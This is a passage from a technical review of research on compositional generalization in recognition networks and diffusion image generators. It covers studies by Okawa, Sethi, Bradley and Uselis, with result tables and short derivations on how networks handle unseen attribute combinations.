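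Their networks turn an image into several vectors called slots, each meant to represent one thing in the image, such as an animal or the background. A simple classifier then reads the labels from the slots, and the score is exact match. The networks were transformers, some with Slot Attention, a module in which the slots compete for parts of the image. Without pre-training, all of them scored at least 99.8% on familiar combinations, but their accuracy on unseen ones depended on the split:

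| Unseen pairing | Slot Attention, with labels | Transformer, with labels | Transformer, without labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal and background | 0.002% | 0.008% | 7.9% |
| Animal and texture | 53.2% | 64.8% | 56.3% |
| Animal and animal | 98.0% | 95.9% | 99.9% |

"Without labels" means that the transformer learned its slots by redrawing images, and only the final classifier used labels.

Brady and colleagues attribute the near-perfect scores in the last row to the animals never overlapping. Each pixel then depends on at most one animal, so the network can process the two independently. This agrees with the earlier finding by Montero and colleagues that networks succeed when attributes affect separate parts of an image. It also means that counting how many attributes differ would have missed the main cause of difficulty here, which is overlap.

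Brady and colleagues then replaced the first part of the network with pre-trained encoders. Two of these, DINOv1 and I-JEPA, were trained on ImageNet without labels. The others, DINOv2, CLIP and SigLIP2, were trained on much larger collections, which for CLIP and SigLIP2 included captions. On unseen pairings of animals and backgrounds, even the ImageNet encoders did better than networks trained from scratch, and the encoders trained on larger collections did better still. The trend was similar but weaker for textures.

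### Why the two studies disagree

The amount of pre-training data can't be the whole explanation, because pre-training on ImageNet helped in one study and hurt in the other. Several other differences between the studies could matter.

The most important question may be whether the held-out combinations were new to the pre-trained encoders. A pairing of an animal and a background can be missing from the PUG training images but common in photographs on the web. The pre-training data may therefore include many examples of that pairing, or of something very like it. Brady and colleagues describe web-scale data as showing visual concepts in many contexts. In that case, pre-training improves accuracy partly by bringing the test closer to the training data, and concept distance measured on PUG alone is too large. ImageNet, however, is unlikely to contain anything close to the flat shapes of dSprites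 or the robot arm of MPI3D.

The encoders also differed in what they had learned during pre-training. The networks of Camposampiero and colleagues had learned to name the object in a photograph. That task rewards ignoring size, position and often colour, the attributes on which the networks were later tested. DINOv1 and I-JEPA learned without class labels, so their training put less pressure on them to discard this information. PUG tests recognition of animals and backgrounds, which is much closer to what networks learn from photographs.

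The third difference is that Camposampiero and colleagues fine-tuned their pre-trained networks on the training combinations, which could overwrite useful features with shortcuts. Brady and colleagues either kept the encoder fixed or trained a small set of added weights. They report the best-performing option for each encoder, which favours pre-training somewhat. Image size may also have contributed, because Camposampiero and colleagues shrank most of their images to 64 × 64 pixels, much smaller than the photographs normally used to pre-train these networks.

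Neither study varied these factors one at a time. Running DINOv2 on the MPI3D splits, with and without full fine-tuning, would separate some of their effects. So would testing the ImageNet-trained ResNets on PUG. For now, the results support only the conclusion that pre-training can help or hurt, depending on what the network learned and how researchers then use it.

### Recognising by redrawing

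Brady and colleagues also improved accuracy without more data, by using a decoder, a network that draws an image from its slots. Their argument starts from a simple case in which the image is a sum of parts, one for each slot:

*f*(*z*₁, *z*₂) = *f*₁(*z*₁) + *f*₂(*z*₂)

Suppose training includes slot values (*a*, *b*), (*a*′, *b*) and (*a*, *b*′), but not (*a*′, *b*′). The missing image is then *f*(*a*′, *b*) + *f*(*a*, *b*′) − *f*(*a*, *b*), so a decoder with this structure can generate it correctly. The full theory also allows some interactions between slots.

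An encoder has to do the reverse and recover the slots from the image. Brady and colleagues prove that the rule it must follow depends on the shape of the set of possible images, including those that never occur in training. A researcher can therefore build the right structure into a decoder but has no comparable way to build it into an encoder. The proof applies only to images generated in this way, and it doesn't rule out an encoder learning the right rule from enough data.

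Researchers can use the decoder for recognition in two ways. In replay, they mix slots from different training images, use the decoder to generate images from the new combinations, and train the encoder on these images. In search, the encoder first estimates the slots for a test image, and the computer then adjusts them step by step until the decoder's output matches the image.

Replay considerably raised accuracy on unseen pairings of animals and backgrounds, and search raised it further. Search also helped with unseen pairings of animals and textures, but replay could not create these pairings because each slot stores an animal together with its texture. The method avoids labelling every attribute to train the encoder, but it can only recombine attributes that are stored in separate slots.

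## Results for image generators

A conditional image generator has the reverse task of a recognition network. It receives attribute values and has to draw an image that matches them. Most graded tests of generators use diffusion models. To train one, researchers add random noise to an image and have the network predict the noise from the noisy image and the image's attribute values. To draw a new image, the trained network starts with pure noise and removes a little at each step, guided by the requested values.

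### The order of learning

Okawa and colleagues ran the first study of diffusion models that graded test combinations by their distance from the training data. They trained a generator on the four combinations 000, 100, 010 and 001, where the digits again stand for shape, size and colour, and then had it generate all eight. (Their paper describes 001 as both a small blue circle and a large blue circle. The second description fits the digit order used here and most of their results.) The training set had 5,000 images of 28 × 28 pixels. They specified each combination as a list of digits, so a text encoder that confuses attributes could not have caused the errors.

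The generator learned to draw the training combinations first, then the three held-out combinations at distance 1, and finally the small blue triangle at distance 2. By epoch 4 (the fourth pass through the training data), it drew roughly the right shapes and sizes, but until about epoch 10 it drew almost everything in red. It learned to draw blue objects at distance 1 around epoch 20 and the small blue triangle around epoch 40. By the end of training, it drew all the held-out combinations correctly.

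The number of rarer attribute values also increased with distance. Small, blue and triangle each appear in only one of the four training combinations. Every combination at distance 1 has two of these values, and the one at distance 2 has all three. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of distance from the effect of rarity. Rarity does matter, more for some attributes than for others. When Okawa and colleagues varied the number of training images of one combination from 0 to 300, about ten large blue circles were enough for the generator to start changing colours, but it learned to change shapes only once the number of large red triangles passed a higher threshold.

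With a fourth attribute, a white or black background, accuracy still rose first at distance 1, then at distance 2 and then at distance 3. The order was the same for a network without global attention, the component that lets distant parts of an image influence each other.

The result only partly replicated on CelebA faces, where the attributes were gender, smiling and hair colour. Accuracy again started to rise at distance 1 before distance 2, but the generator learned one combination at distance 1 before the training combinations. Okawa and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of women in the dataset. Some combinations also never reached full accuracy, which they attribute to limited training time.

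*What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (2025) compared two kinds of generator on the same three facial attributes, with four training combinations and held-out ones at distances 1 and 2. One was a diffusion transformer, which is trained on continuous values, and the other was MaskGIT, which assembles an image from a fixed set of discrete codes. Across a range of image and video tasks, the study links success on new combinations to continuous training objectives and to complete information about the attributes during training. MaskGIT lacked some of the ability to generate new combinations, and adding a continuous objective restored part of it.

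### A toy model of the delay

Okawa and colleagues explain the order of learning with the toy model described earlier. If *p* is the chance of learning a skill at each training step, the network still lacks that skill after *t* steps with probability (1 − *p*)^*t*, so it has all *n* skills that a combination requires with probability

*P*(*n*) = (1 − (1 − *p*)^*t*)^*n*

Setting *P*(*n*) equal to a threshold *P*\* and solving for *t* gives the number of steps required, rounded up to a whole number:

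*t*\* = log(1 − *P*\*^(1/*n*)) / log(1 − *p*)

With *p* = 0.05 and a threshold of 0.9, the network needs 45 steps for one skill, 58 for two and 66 for three. Each doubling of the number of skills, *n*, adds about 13 steps, so even needing many skills does not delay a combination very long.

The network in this model never forgets a skill, so *P*(*n*) approaches 1 for every *n* as training continues. The model therefore predicts a delay but no permanent failure.

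The model also treats the skills as independent, which the measurements don't fully support. Okawa and colleagues found that colour accuracy rose later for combinations at greater distances. The generator could already draw blue objects at distance 1 when it was still drawing the small triangle in red. If changing the colour were a single skill, the generator would learn it once, and colour accuracy would rise at the same time for every combination. Only exact-match accuracy would lag, because it requires the other skills too.

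*Swing-by Dynamics in Concept Learning and Compositional Generalization* (2024) mathematically analyses the training of simple networks and finds that the order of learning follows the compositional structure of the data. The analysis also predicts that error on unseen combinations can fall, rise and fall again early in training, and the study found this pattern in text-conditioned diffusion models. A checkpoint saved during the rise would therefore do worse on unseen combinations than one saved shortly before.

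### A failure at distance 1

Okawa and colleagues also found a failure that the toy model can't explain. When trained on the adversarial set described earlier (000, 100, 001 and 111), the generator drew small triangles instead of the two small circles (010 and 011), although both circles are at distance 1 from the training data.

The researchers then tried to repair the generator by fine-tuning it, or training it further on a slightly different dataset. Adding the large blue triangle (101) did not help, which is not surprising because the only small object in the data was still a triangle. Adding one of the missing small circles supplied the relevant evidence, but training on it overwrote what the generator had learned about the other combinations. Even a learning rate as high as in the original training did not fix the problem.

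Further experiments in the appendix make the obvious explanation less convincing, which is that the generator could not learn size separately from shape because no two combinations in the adversarial set differ only in size. Okawa and colleagues flipped the standard and adversarial sets along two axes of the cube, which leaves all the distances within each set unchanged. They describe the flips by direction, so the codes of the flipped sets below are reconstructed from which combinations the generator got wrong.

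| Training set | Does size ever change alone? | Only small training object | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: 000, 100, 010, 001 | yes | circle | all correct |
| Standard, shape flipped: 100, 000, 110, 101 | yes | triangle | triangles instead of small circles |
| Standard, colour flipped: 001, 101, 011, 000 | yes | circle | all correct |
| Adversarial: 000, 100, 001, 111 | no | triangle | triangles instead of small circles |
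| Adversarial, shape flipped: 100, 000, 101, 011 | no | circle | all correct |
| Adversarial, colour flipped: 001, 101, 000, 110 | no | triangle | triangles instead of small circles |

If the reconstruction is right, the results depend on the shape of the only small object in training, not on whether size ever changes while the other attributes stay fixed. The generator could produce small triangles after training on small circles, but it could not produce small circles after training on small triangles. Okawa and colleagues describe this as a bias towards triangles for small objects. A researcher who tried only one version of each set would have missed this bias and probably attributed the results to the layout of the training combinations.

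### Abilities that ordinary requests don't reveal

A generator may also be able to draw a combination but fail because it processes the request incorrectly. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (2024), Park, Okawa and colleagues tested this with circles that varied in colour and size. They trained diffusion models on large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked for small blue ones, which are at distance 1.

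The models first learned whichever attribute changed the image more. Park and colleagues call the image's sensitivity to an attribute its concept signal, and they varied it by changing the contrast between red and blue or the difference between large and small. When asked for a small blue circle, a model at first drew something closer to a large blue circle if colour had the stronger signal, or a small red one if size did. Early in training, the models therefore behaved much like the copier, which repeats a training combination. Later, their outputs shifted quite suddenly towards the correct combination.

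Park and colleagues tested saved checkpoints in three ways to find out when the models became able to draw small blue circles. First, they used an ordinary request. Second, they exaggerated the colour in the request, for example by changing its red, green and blue values from (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) to (0.3, 0.3, 0.7). Third, they added the component for "blue" to the network's internal code for the request. In all five runs, the second and third methods produced small blue circles from about 6,000 training steps. Ordinary requests worked after about 8,000 steps in some runs and never worked in others.

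Replacing the request-reading part of an earlier checkpoint with the same part from the end of training also worked, starting with checkpoints from about 6,000 steps. This suggests that later training mostly connects the request to an ability the network already has.

Interventions that pushed the network towards blue failed before about 6,000 training steps, so they only work once the network has learned something relevant. This is evidence against the objection that the researchers supplied the missing ability themselves. The interventions still don't show that the network can find the right combination from the request alone, which is what a test on held-out combinations measures.

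The gap between what a model can generate and what it generates when prompted can last throughout training. On CelebA, a model prompted for women with hats still drew women without hats after two million training steps, although changing the model's internals produced women with hats from about 500,000 steps.

Incomplete descriptions also widened the gap between results for ordinary and exaggerated requests. Park and colleagues trained models on red circles, blue circles and red triangles, but removed the word "red" from some of the descriptions of red triangles. As they removed it more often, the triangles that the models produced when asked for blue ones changed from blue to purple to red. When the word was missing from half of the descriptions, three of five runs still failed on ordinary requests after 2,000 steps, while accuracy on exaggerated requests reached 100% after about 1,000.

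### Visual Generative Lab

Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, introduced Visual Generative Lab, a much broader set of tests covering six attributes: size, position, rotation, count, shape and colour. The standard network is a diffusion transformer with about 22 million parameters, trained from scratch on 64 × 64 pixel images. They scored its images by direct measurement, such as calculating an object's radius from its area. These measurements were always right on correctly drawn test images, so scoring errors are less of a concern than with a trained scoring network.

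For pairs of attributes, they sort requests into four categories.

| Category | Values requested | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| A | both seen, and seen together | familiar combinations |
| B | both seen, but never together | unseen combinations |
| C | one outside the training range | value extrapolation |
| D | both outside the training range | value extrapolation |

Only category B tests recombination. Because there are two attributes, all of its combinations are at distance 1. The results therefore show how much accuracy can vary at the same distance.

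Sethi and colleagues trained models on about 25%, 50% or 75% of the possible combinations of each pair. The table gives their accuracy in category B, averaged over six seeds, with the attributes in the order listed.

| Pair | 25% coverage | 50% coverage | 75% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour, position | 97%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% |
| Colour, shape | 95%, 93% | 96%, 98% | 100%, 100% |
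| Colour, count | 80%, 38% | 96%, 38% | 100%, 97% |
| Position, size | 100%, 46% | 100%, 96% | 100%, 100% |
| Position, shape | 98%, 13% | 100%, 55% | 100%, 100% |
| Position, rotation | 65%, 6% | 95%, 74% | 100%, 100% |
| Size, shape | 26%, 34% | 51%, 83% | 72%, 94% |
| Shape, count | 13%, 70% | 14%, 84% | 10%, 46% |

The models were at least 99% accurate on training combinations, so the low scores reflect difficulty with new combinations. Six of the eight pairs reached at least 97% on both attributes at 75% coverage. At 25% coverage, accuracy on one attribute ranged from 6% to 100%, even though every combination in the table is at the same concept distance.

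Size and shape were also a difficult pair for most of the recognition networks tested by Camposampiero and colleagues. For the image generators, one reason may be that the number used for size is the radius of a circle but half the side of a square, so the same number gives different areas. Many of the errors were also small. Two thirds of the size errors at 75% coverage were triangles of one size that were drawn about 8% too large, when the test allowed about 5%.

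Shape and count was the only pair that did not improve with more coverage. In 79% of the images at 75% coverage, the objects merged into one. The scoring program counts a merged object as having the wrong shape, so the 10% score for shape partly reflects a failure to keep the objects apart.

The models in the table also received more training images as coverage increased, so Sethi and colleagues ran a separate test of colour and shape with a fixed number of images. Higher coverage still raised accuracy, even though it left fewer images of each combination. Training on more images of the same combinations had no consistent effect. Across datasets of about 15,000 images with different numbers of shapes and colours, exact-match accuracy was around 40% when each shape appeared with an average of two colours, between 59% and 100% with four, and 100% with six or more.

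Runs varied widely near the threshold. With four shapes, eight colours and 50% coverage, three runs with different seeds but the same training combinations scored between 69% and 100%. Of five other random choices of training combinations, four gave 100% and one gave 87.5%.

### Beyond the training range

To test single attributes, Sethi and colleagues trained image generators on circles with radii from 5 to 20 pixels, circles with centres up to 18 pixels from the middle of the image in each direction, and arrows at angles from 45° to 315°. Accuracy fell as the requested value moved away from these ranges.

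| Attribute | Distance outside the training range | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 1–2 pixels | 100% |
| Size | 3 pixels | 73% |
| Size | 4–6 pixels | 44% |
| Size | 7–10 pixels | 0% |
| Position | 4.6 pixels | 49% |
| Position | 5.8 pixels | 11% |
| Rotation | 1–18° | 96% |
| Rotation | 19–37° | 52% |
| Rotation | 38–45° | 44% |

All three seeds drew large circles correctly at least half of the time up to 24 pixels, and all failed at 27 pixels and above. For small circles, they succeeded at 3 pixels and failed at 1.

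On values outside the training range, a rule that always returns the nearest training value scores 7% for size, 11% for rotation and 0% for position. The models averaged 52%, 68% and 30%, so they did extrapolate somewhat. For values between the training values, however, the same rule scores 100% on position and rotation because the training values are so close together. The models' near-perfect scores on those values are therefore not evidence that they learned anything more general.

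Averages are particularly misleading for rotation. Of ten models trained on the same data with different seeds, four were almost perfect at every angle outside the training range, with average errors below 2°. Three others had average errors of 8° to 15°, and the remaining three had errors of 43° to 59° and often drew blobs instead of arrows near 0°. All ten were equally accurate within the training range, so their accuracy there could not show which ones would extrapolate. Results for count also varied between seeds. Models trained on two to seven objects averaged 52.5% on zero, one, eight and nine, but one of the three seeds failed on all of these except zero.

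Increasing the training set from 10,000 to 80,000 images, with about the same number of training steps, made no clear difference to extrapolation. The form of the request mattered much more. When Sethi and colleagues replaced the numbers in the request with sentences, processed by a pre-trained text encoder, accuracy on sizes between those in the training set fell from 97% to 13%. The model still drew every training size correctly, so it had apparently learned the sentences as separate labels rather than as points on a scale.

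### An unfamiliar position damages other attributes

If a network handled each attribute separately, an unfamiliar value of one attribute would not stop it from getting the others right. Sethi and colleagues tested this by asking models trained at 75% coverage for images with a position outside the training range and familiar values of the other attributes.

| Attributes in the model | Attribute measured | Position in range | Position out of range |
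|---|---|---|---|
| Position, size | size | 100% | 9% |
| Position, rotation | rotation | 100% | 54% |
| Position, shape | shape | 100% | 33% |
| Position, colour | colour | 100% | 100% |
| All but count and rotation | size | 100% | 80% |
| All but count and rotation | shape | 100% | 32% |
| All but count and rotation | colour | 100% | 100% |

The effect was mostly one-way. An out-of-range position reduced shape accuracy, but an unfamiliar size or rotation left position accuracy at 100%. The drop in shape accuracy also varied between runs. In two training runs with position, size and shape, it left shape accuracy at 20% in one and 60% in the other.

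Many of these images contained a malformed object that matched none of the shapes. Such an object can still be the right colour, which may be why colour accuracy remained high. The network may be confusing one shape with another at unfamiliar positions, or it may be unable to draw a complete object there. In either case, when an image has one unseen value, a low exact-match score can reflect errors on attributes whose requested values were familiar.

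### Adding diffusion models together

The experiments so far asked one model for a new combination. Another approach combines the model's predictions for different requests while generating the image. Soiffer, Squires and colleagues argued in *Catastrophic Compositional Generation* (June 2026) that this often fails with ordinary diffusion models.

Suppose a model can draw empty rooms, rooms with a couch and rooms with a painting. If the two objects are independent, the probability of an image *x* of a room with both is proportional to

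*P*(*x* | couch) × *P*(*x* | painting) / *P*(*x* | empty)

A diffusion model learns the score, which is the gradient of the logarithm of the probability. It gives the direction in which to change an image to make it more probable. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the score for a room with both objects is

score(couch) + score(painting) − score(empty)

This is the same kind of sum that built the missing corner of the cube from the other corners.

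Soiffer and colleagues give two reasons why the sum may produce the wrong images. First, the formula holds for clean images but not, in general, for the noisy intermediate images that a diffusion model works with. Second, the network's learned scores are inaccurate for images unlike those in its training data.

Feynman-Kac correction addresses the first problem by drawing several candidate images at once and repeatedly copying those that fit the intended distribution better. This problem does not arise if each object affects its own part of the image independently, because the sum of exact scores is then correct at every noise level. Soiffer and colleagues prove that the correction has no effect in that case. Even then, if the scores are learned, the correction responds only to errors in the scores and can make those errors worse.

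They demonstrated this with two-dimensional points instead of images. The base distribution was a cloud of points, and each condition changed its spread in one direction. For a model trained on 10,000 samples, the table gives the distance between the generated and correct distributions, where 0 is a perfect match.

| Correct distribution | Scores | No correction | 256 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
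| Well covered by training data | learned | 0.075 | 0.078 |
| Well covered by training data | exact | 0.035 | 0.035 |
| Mostly outside training data | learned | 0.39 | 2.82 |
| Mostly outside training data | exact | 0.11 | 0.11 |

The exact scores serve as the reference in each case because their distance comes mostly from the limited number of points. Simply adding the learned scores, without correction, gave about twice the reference distance when the training data covered the correct distribution well and 3.5 times when it did not. In the poorly covered case, correction with 256 candidates raised the distance to about 25 times the reference.

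In another setting, the two conditions were not independent, so adding the scores without the correction gave the wrong distribution even when the scores were exact. The correction helped considerably with exact scores, but with learned scores it still made the results worse outside the training data.

For more realistic images, Soiffer and colleagues used rooms with a couch and either a painting or a coffee table. Paintings hang on the wall and rarely overlap with couches, whereas tables and couches both take up floor space. When training images often showed both objects, the corrected method could draw both pairs. When such images were rare, the method sometimes drew couches with paintings but never with tables, and many of the rooms were distorted.

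This experiment is less conclusive than the one with points because its evidence is sample images without accuracy scores. The two objects also appeared together in about 1.7% of the training images for each condition, so the experiment tests rare combinations, not ones at a positive concept distance. The broader claim that no method of this kind can work efficiently in such cases is a conjecture about models with standard training and no design features for recombination.

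### Local mechanisms

Bradley (2025), in *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion*, examined when a single model can draw more objects than appeared in any of its training images. The models were trained on CLEVR images with one to three objects and conditioned on the objects' positions.

The most successful design used a 16 × 16 grid with every object marked as the request. If each cell counts as an attribute with two values, occupied or empty, a request for seven objects differs from every training combination in at least four cells, so its concept distance is at least 4. The model drew exactly seven objects in 79% of the images it generated for these requests.

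Two other models had the same architecture and training images but received different requests. One received the grid with only one randomly chosen object marked, and the other received a list of all the objects' coordinates. The table shows the largest number of objects each model could draw by a fairly generous standard, which required the exact number at least half of the time and no more than two objects missing at least 90% of the time.

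| Request | Network | Trained on 1–3 objects | Trained on 1–5 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, all objects marked | standard | 7 | 10 |
| Grid, one object marked | standard | 2 | 3 |
| List of all positions | standard | 3 | 6 |
| Grid, one object marked | local | 9 | 10 |
| List of all positions | local | 9 | not tested |

Bradley attributes the differences to what the score at each pixel depends on. The score is local if it depends only on relevant pixels, usually nearby ones, and on the relevant part of the request. For example, when a model with a local score draws an object on the left, the score there does not depend on a request for another object on the right.

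The argument starts from images that divide into separate regions, each controlled by one part of the request:

*P*(*x* | requests) = *P* × *P*(region 1 | request 1) × *P*(region 2 | request 2) × …

The logarithm of this product is a sum with one term per region. The score at a pixel in region 1 is the derivative of the sum with respect to that pixel. Only the term for region 1 contributes to this derivative, so the score depends only on region 1 and request 1. Bradley also proves the converse, so images have this structure exactly when their scores are local in this way. Real CLEVR objects can overlap and cast shadows on each other, but a further proof shows that approximate independence gives approximately local scores.

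The trained models fit this account. At high noise levels, when the rough layout of the image takes shape, the successful grid model responded mainly to requests near each pixel, while the two unsuccessful models did not.

Bradley tested whether locality causes the improvement by building a network that draws the image in small overlapping patches and gives each patch only the requests that fall inside it. With one marked object per training image, the limit rose from two objects to nine. The failure returned when the patches were as large as the whole image. Even after training on single objects only, the local network could draw up to five, although some merged. With lists of positions, the local network also reached nine but often put objects in the wrong places.

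### How the three accounts fit together

Soiffer and colleagues describe a different part of the problem from Bradley, although they seem to reach opposite conclusions. Consider a room with a couch and a painting. Adding exact scores would give the right result, but an ordinary network has to estimate the scores for a whole room that looks unlike most of its training images. A local network has an easier task because the area around the couch resembles its training images whether or not there is a painting on the wall, so those images don't need to include the whole room. This fits the suggestion by Soiffer and colleagues that better recombination requires changes to the architecture or training, but they did not test a local network.

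The coverage results of Sethi and colleagues suggest that training on more combinations of attributes would help. If a shape appears with only two colours, a network can fit the training images while treating shape and colour as linked. More pairings make that harder and also bring more of the possible images close to the training data. An out-of-range position still does damage at 75% coverage, which shows that some links remain. In Bradley's terms, the part of the network's prediction that should depend only on the requested shape also depends on the requested position.

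Locality in the image is less useful for attributes that affect the same pixels, such as shape and size. But Sethi and colleagues found colour and shape easy to recombine, even though they also share pixels. Bradley therefore extends the theory to a network's internal features, where two attributes could be separate even if they overlap in the image.

The evidence for this extension is weaker. If the theory held in SDXL, a large text-to-image model, the internal changes caused by an animal and by an art style would have a similarity of 0. Bradley measured average similarities of 0.27 to 0.33 between such categories, compared with 0.41 to 0.47 within them. The internal features separated the categories only slightly better than the pixels did. A more direct test would be to build separate features for shape, size and colour into a generator and check whether the generator still learns the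 small blue triangle later than the combinations at distance 1.

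## Which training combinations make distant ones learnable

Image generators recombined attributes better after training on more combinations, but not after training on more images of the same ones. Uselis and colleagues found the same pattern in recognition networks. They trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch on their (*n*, *k*) grid with *n* = 3 values per attribute, using 7,500, 15,000 and 30,000 images, and up to 120,000 for two of the datasets. Even with four times as many images, accuracy on unseen combinations was 60% to 80% lower than on familiar ones.

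That experiment used *k* = 1, meaning one training combination per value, so the networks could fit the training data without separating the attributes. The MPI3D photographs provide stronger evidence because extra images did not help even when each value appeared in two combinations.

Accuracy rose when Uselis and colleagues added training combinations for a fixed set of values, and also when they added values while keeping *k* the same. The second change lowers coverage, so coverage can't be the only factor. In a comparison on coloured digits that kept the number of images at 60,000, accuracy on unseen combinations was 66% when each digit appeared in four of ten colours and 95% when it appeared in eight. A vision transformer also improved, from 71% to 94.5%.

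Variety in the training data also mattered more than quantity when networks answered questions about pictures. Berlot-Attwell, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute Diversity Determines the Systematicity Gap in VQA*, introduced CLEVR-HOPE, a dataset of questions about coloured blocks. Each of its 29 training sets omits one pair of attribute values, such as "rubber cylinder", from both the pictures and the questions. They trained LXMERT, a transformer that processes images and text, on 25,000, 200,000 or 560,000 examples. More data improved accuracy on the omitted pair, but the average gap in accuracy between familiar and omitted pairs levelled off at 5 to 6 points.

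The gap depended on how many combinations the two attributes allow. For pairs of attributes with six combinations, such as material and shape, the gap settled at 7 to 14 points. For pairs with 16 or 24, all of which included colour, it was usually close to zero. Colour might be easy to recombine, so Berlot-Attwell and colleagues also varied the number of colour-shape combinations in training from 4 to 24, and the gap again grew as that number fell. However, LXMERT relies on a pre-trained object detector, which may already separate some of the attributes.

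### Codes that add up

Why would variety help? A network's internal code for an image is a list of numbers, or vector. In a linearly factored representation, this vector is the sum of one vector for each value:

code(small blue triangle) = **small** + **blue** + **triangle**

Changing red to blue then shifts the code by the same amount for every shape and size, so a network that has learned the shift from circles can apply it to triangles.

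Uselis and colleagues used R², the share of the variation in the codes that the sums explain, to measure how closely their trained networks' codes followed this rule. They also trained a linear classifier on the codes of all combinations, including the held-out ones, to check whether the codes contained the attributes at all. The results fell into three phases as coverage increased.

| Coverage | Attributes readable from the code | Structure of the code | Accuracy on unseen combinations |
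|---|---|---|---|
| under 10% | less than 80% correct | entangled | chance |
| 25% to 75% | 100% correct | partly additive | 60% to 80% |
| over 75% | 100% correct | R² above 0.8 | above 90% on most datasets |

The phases compare networks trained with different coverage, not stages in the training of one network. Their boundaries are approximate, and the paper's own summary puts the start of the middle phase at 10%. In the middle phase, the code contains all the information needed, but a classifier trained only on familiar combinations still misclassifies the unseen ones. In the last phase, the vectors for the two attributes also point in nearly perpendicular directions, so changing one attribute barely affects how the other is classified.

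Additive structure and accuracy both rise with coverage, so the measurements alone do not show that one causes the other. The argument for a causal link rests on working out what additive codes make possible.

### Inferring a combination by addition

The digits again stand for shape, size and colour, so 000 is the large red circle and 111 the small blue triangle. Suppose training contains 000, 100, 010 and 001. The small blue triangle is at distance 2, but if the codes are linearly factored,

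code(100) + code(010) + code(001) − 2 × code(000)

= (**triangle** + **large** + **red**) + (**circle** + **small** + **red**) + (**circle** + **large** + **blue**) − 2 × (**circle** + **large** + **red**)

= **triangle** + **small** + **blue** = code(111)

The training combinations therefore fix the code of 111 exactly, even though none of them shares more than one value with it.

A combination at distance 1 can be impossible to infer. Suppose there are two colours and two shapes, and the training data contain only red circles, (1,1), and blue squares, (2,2). If the colour vectors are **a**₁ and **a**₂ and the shape vectors are **b**₁ and **b**₂, training fixes the sums **a**₁ + **b**₁ and **a**₂ + **b**₂. Adding any vector **v** to **a**₁ and subtracting it from **b**₁ leaves both sums unchanged, but it changes the code for the red square, (1,2), from **a**₁ + **b**₂ to **a**₁ + **b**₂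 + **v**. Since **v** could be anything, the training data place no constraint on the red square's code.

Even when the sum exists, ordinary training may not find it. Suppose a linear classifier for size gives positive scores for "small" and negative scores for "large". It classifies all four training combinations correctly, scoring 000 at −1, 100 at −3, 001 at −3 and 010 at +1. Its score for the small blue triangle is the same sum as before, −3 + 1 − 3 + 2 = −3, so it wrongly classifies the triangle as large. The classifier counts "triangle" and "blue" as evidence of large size, which is reasonable because every triangle and every blue object in training is large.

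Real codes also add up only approximately, and the errors grow with distance. If each training code has an independent error with variance 1, the sum for 110 (100 + 010 − 000) has an error variance of 3. The sum for 111 (100 + 010 + 001 − 2 × 000) has an error variance of 7, because doubling a code quadruples its error variance. With a fourth attribute and the same pattern of training combinations, the variance at distance 3 is 13. So accuracy may fall with distance even for a network that recombines its attributes.

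Greater coverage reduces this error. If training includes all seven other combinations, the network can use

code(111) = ½ × [code(110) + code(101) + code(011)] − ½ × code(000)

which has an error variance of only 1. The same calculation gives the right order for CLEVR-HOPE. There the training data determine each missing pair by addition, since only one pair is missing. For attributes with *a* and *b* values, the error variance of that pair is (*a* + *b* − 1)/((*a* − 1)(*b* − 1)). It is 3 for size and material, 2 for material and shape, 1.3 for material and colour, and 0.7 for colour and shape. The calculation ignores how LXMERT really works, but it shows how variety can matter even when the training data already contain enough information.

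### When two combinations per value are enough

Uselis and colleagues prove that, with linearly factored codes, two training combinations per value are enough to construct a linear classifier that gets every unseen combination right. The proposition covers two attributes with *n* values each, and assumes that the codes of all combinations, seen and unseen, are exactly additive and that the 2*n* value vectors span 2*n* − 1 dimensions. The second condition keeps the attributes distinguishable. Without it, changing red to blue could move the code exactly as changing circle to triangle does, and a red triangle and a blue circle would then have the same code.

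The training combinations also have to be connected, a condition missing from the proposition. In the grid below, every colour and every shape appears in exactly two training combinations.

| | Shape 1 | Shape 2 | Shape 3 | Shape 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour 1 | train | train | test | test |
| Colour 2 | train | train | test | test |
| Colour 3 | test | test | train | train |
| Colour 4 | test | test | train | train |

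The two blocks share no colour or shape, so adding a vector to the codes for colours 1 and 2 and subtracting it from the codes for shapes 1 and 2 changes all eight test codes but none of the training codes. Two training combinations per value are therefore not enough to determine the test codes here. Training on colour 1 with shape 3 as well would link the blocks and determine the other seven.

The proof avoids this problem because it uses the (*n*, *k*) grid, where each value overlaps with the next in a cycle. For *k* = 2 or more, the cycle connects all the values. The proof does make a small error in describing its 2*n* equations as independent, when only 2*n* − 1 of them are. Adding one vector to every colour and subtracting it from every shape still satisfies all the equations. The error is harmless because this change also leaves the codes of the unseen combinations unchanged.

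Each value does not need to appear in two combinations, either. Pairing one colour with every shape and one shape with every colour gives 2*n* − 1 connected combinations, in which most values appear only once. At *k* = 1, the grid instead has *n* isolated combinations, so addition could not have solved the test even with four times as many images.

At *n* = 3 and *k* = 2, the six training combinations determine the other three, but accuracy on them was much lower for some attributes, such as the digit in the coloured-digit images. The proposition assumes additive codes, so it does not guarantee that a network will learn them from so few combinations. In the experiments, strongly additive codes appeared only when coverage was above about 75%.

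### Any number of attributes

Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Risk Minimization*, proved a related result for any number of attributes, based on a different assumption from additive codes. In their model, each value gives every possible image a penalty, called an energy, and images with a low total penalty are more probable:

*P*(*x* | *z*) = exp(−*E*₁(*x*, *z*₁) − … − *E*_m(*x*, *z*_m)) / *Z*(*z*)

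Here *x* is an image, *z* is a combination of *m* attributes, and *Z*(*z*) makes the probabilities add up to one. One energy could score the image for a triangle, another for small size and a third for blue. The attributes' effects on the pixels don't have to add up, which is useful because the effects of a single object's shape and colour don't.

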